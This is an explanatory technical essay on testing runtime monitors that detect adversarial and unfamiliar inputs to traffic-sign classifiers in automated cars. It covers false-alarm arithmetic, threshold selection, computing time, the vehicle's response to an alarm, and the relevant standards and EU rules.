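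In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They combined each of three standard image sets with nine kinds of altered or unfamiliar data, including DeepFool, FGSM and PGD images, and tested two networks on every combination. Even for unknown classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case, and it did worse on corrupted and attacked images. They conclude that monitors should be tested on how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs. This seems right for a car, since the planner acts on the label.

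Some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. Suppose 100 attacks succeed, of which 90 confuse two similar warning signs and 10 turn "stop" into a speed limit. A monitor that catches 88 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 has detected 90% of the attacks but only 20% of the dangerous errors. This could easily happen with a monitor that looks for near-ties, because an attacker who wants a particular label can keep altering the image until the classifier is confident in it. A test report should therefore list the dangerous confusions separately.

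In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures that take the rest of the system into account. Safety gain is the benefit from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss of useful operation. In a simple count, a monitor that removes 70 of 100 dangerous errors but discards 200 correct labels has a safety gain of 70, a residual hazard of 30 and an availability cost of 200. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same measures to a 2025 perception monitor and notes that unnecessary interventions make perception less available.

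### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a car has to use one. The table compares two invented monitors. For monitor A, 5% of the clean images score higher than every attacked image, and the other 95% score lower than all of them. For monitor B, 80% of the attacked images score higher than every clean image, and the other 20% score lower than all of them.

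| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 95% | 80% |
| Attacks detected at a 5% false alarm rate | 100% | 80% |
| Attacks detected at a 1% false alarm rate | 0% | 80% |

Monitor A has the better AUROC but is useless if the car can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of valid inputs. It also looks perfect by a common research measure, the detection rate when the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. In a car that checks 30 frames a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean 5,400 false alarms an hour.

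A monitor's detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million images, so only about 9% of its alarms would come from an attack.

### Choosing the threshold

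A monitor's performance depends partly on the images used to set its threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared four choices of images for 24 monitors and nine threats, including DeepFool. Clean images combined with examples of the threat in the test gave the best thresholds. Adding the eight other threats made the thresholds worse, because the alarm scores became too spread out. For an unknown threat, clean images alone worked better than clean images mixed with other threats.

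A monitor whose threshold was tuned on DeepFool inputs will tend to do better on DeepFool than on an attack nobody foresaw. The tester should keep some attacks out of the tuning and report the results on those attacks separately. Dang and colleagues used small standard images and no traffic signs, so the size of this effect on a sign classifier is unknown.

The formula used to choose the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first maximised F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The resulting monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. They then tried the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct labels accepted, which avoids this problem.

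The geometric mean still doesn't account for the consequences of an alarm. A threshold that catches 90% of errors with 10% false alarms scores √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.90, while one that catches 70% with 1% false alarms scores √(0.7 × 0.99) = 0.83. The first threshold scores higher, but it would cause 10,800 false alarms an hour if the car checked every frame. For a vehicle, it makes more sense to fix the tolerable number of false alarms and then maximise the share of dangerous errors caught.

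The monitor's training data can also be improved with little effort by leaving out images that the classifier mislabels. When Guérin and colleagues did this for a monitor based on the range of normal features, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

### False alarms per hour

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that checks every frame with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. If the monitor checks only cropped signs, and the car passes one sign a minute and classifies each in 80 frames, the monitor makes 4,800 checks an hour and the same rate gives about 48 false alarms.

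Standard test sets are too small to establish a much lower false-alarm rate. If a monitor raised no false alarms on the GTSRB test images, the upper limit on its rate would again be 0.024%, or 26 false alarms an hour if it checks every frame. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours, a team would need about 300 hours of representative driving without one.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by responding only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would produce three in a row about once every nine hours. Waiting for three alarms delays the response by at least two frames, or 0.07 seconds, in which a car at 85 km/h travels 1.6 metres. At 10 frames a second, which Cheng and colleagues use as a realistic example, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the car travels 4.7 metres.

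The delay is longer if the monitor misses some of the attacked frames. With a detection rate of 90% per frame, the monitor takes 3.7 frames on average to raise three alarms in a row. With a rate of 50%, it takes 14 frames, or almost half a second at 30 frames a second, and the car covers 11 metres in that time.

However, neighbouring frames look alike, so their false alarms are not independent. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but after one false alarm the next frame has an 80% chance of another. The 1,080 alarms an hour then come in about 216 runs with an average length of five frames. About 64% of these runs last at least three frames, which gives about 138 false alarms an hour instead of one every nine hours. A developer has to measure how often false alarms repeat on continuous video, because shuffling the test images separates neighbouring frames.

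If the car responds only after three alarms in a row, an attacker can also avoid a response by repeatedly attacking two frames and leaving the next one alone. Two-thirds of the labels would then be wrong, and a majority vote over the frames would accept the wrong label. Requiring three alarms within any five frames would trigger a response to this attack. If alarms were independent, this rule would cause at most about one false alarm an hour.

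### Computing time

A monitor has to finish before the planner acts on the label. Ferreira and colleagues timed their three monitors on a laptop processor, with the classifier and monitor processing one image at a time.

| Monitor | Classifier | Monitor | Monitor's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the image | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 98.9 MB |
| Range of internal features | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 6.4 MB |
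| Adjusted confidence | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 1.5 MB |

Only the confidence monitor can run in the 33 milliseconds between frames, and only if each frame contains a single sign. Ferreira and colleagues write that all three monitors, apart from one variant of the feature monitor, needed no more than 0.07 seconds, but in their table the reconstruction monitor took three times that long. These times would be different on a car's hardware, so it is more informative to compare each monitor with the small classifier it checked. Each took at least 25 times as long as the classifier.

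Methods that classify many altered copies of an image multiply the classifier's computing time. A car could run such a check only on signs that would change its speed or path, or only after a faster monitor has raised an alarm. In the second case, the slower check never runs on inputs that the fast monitor misses, so the test has to cover both together.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are false. Ignoring the label from one frame makes almost no difference if the car has 79 other frames of the same sign, so a false alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable for that response, but braking 48 times an hour for no reason is unacceptable. A car can therefore use a low threshold for discarding labels and a much higher one for slowing down.

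Another sensor can help if it measures the same thing. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare the objects found by a camera network with those found by a lidar network. The check covers a region around the car that depends on its speed and steering angle, and a disagreement there can trigger a safety response. They tried the method only on a model car in a laboratory. The comparison could reveal a false obstacle, but lidar can't check what a sign says. For that, the car needs a map or a second camera whose images the attacker hasn't altered.

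The software can also fall back on a less specific label. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, suggest replacing an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". For signs, the planner could prepare for whichever of the two most likely labels calls for more caution. This should work well against unmodified DeepFool, because an image just past the boundary usually has its original label in second place, but an attacker who knows the rule can push that label below second place.

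Slowing down gives the car more time to read the sign, but Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey that emergency braking can itself be dangerous on a motorway. A handover to a driver may take too long, and at SAE Level 4 and above, the car can't rely on a driver. Aslam and colleagues conclude that such cars must still be able to drive after a fault and reach a safe state by themselves.

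If an alarm makes the car stop, an attacker can also stop the car by triggering the monitor, without changing the classifier's label. The test plan should therefore include images that an attacker has altered to trigger the monitor but that the classifier still labels correctly.

The last test should run the whole driving system in simulation. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues cites work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. A simulator can replay the same attack with and without the monitor, so the developer can count missed stops, collisions and unnecessary braking in each case. Simulated images differ from those of a real camera, so the false alarm rate still has to be measured on recorded driving.

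### Standards and law

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from the limits of a system's design rather than from broken parts. It uses the term functional insufficiency, which Schotschneider and colleagues apply to neural networks that fail on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Under the standard, manufacturers should look for conditions that trigger such failures and keep watching for new ones after release. It excludes cybersecurity threats, however, so it applies to a classifier that fails in fog but not to a deliberate DeepFool attack.

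Aslam and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 and the older functional safety standard ISO 26262 are difficult to apply to perception, because both rely on a complete specification of what the system should do, whereas a neural network learns from examples. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and covers both development and operation. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

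UN Regulation 155 is binding for new vehicles in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, take measures to detect and prevent attacks, monitor vehicles in service and make it possible to analyse attacks. If a manufacturer finds in its risk assessment that someone could alter the camera images, it must address that risk. A runtime monitor is one possible measure, but the regulation does not prescribe a particular kind of monitor.

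The EU AI Act is the most explicit about adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. But Article 2 exempts systems covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules from most of the act, including Article 15. The European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, so they may affect car makers indirectly. Neither the act nor Regulation 155 sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, so manufacturers must justify their own figures.
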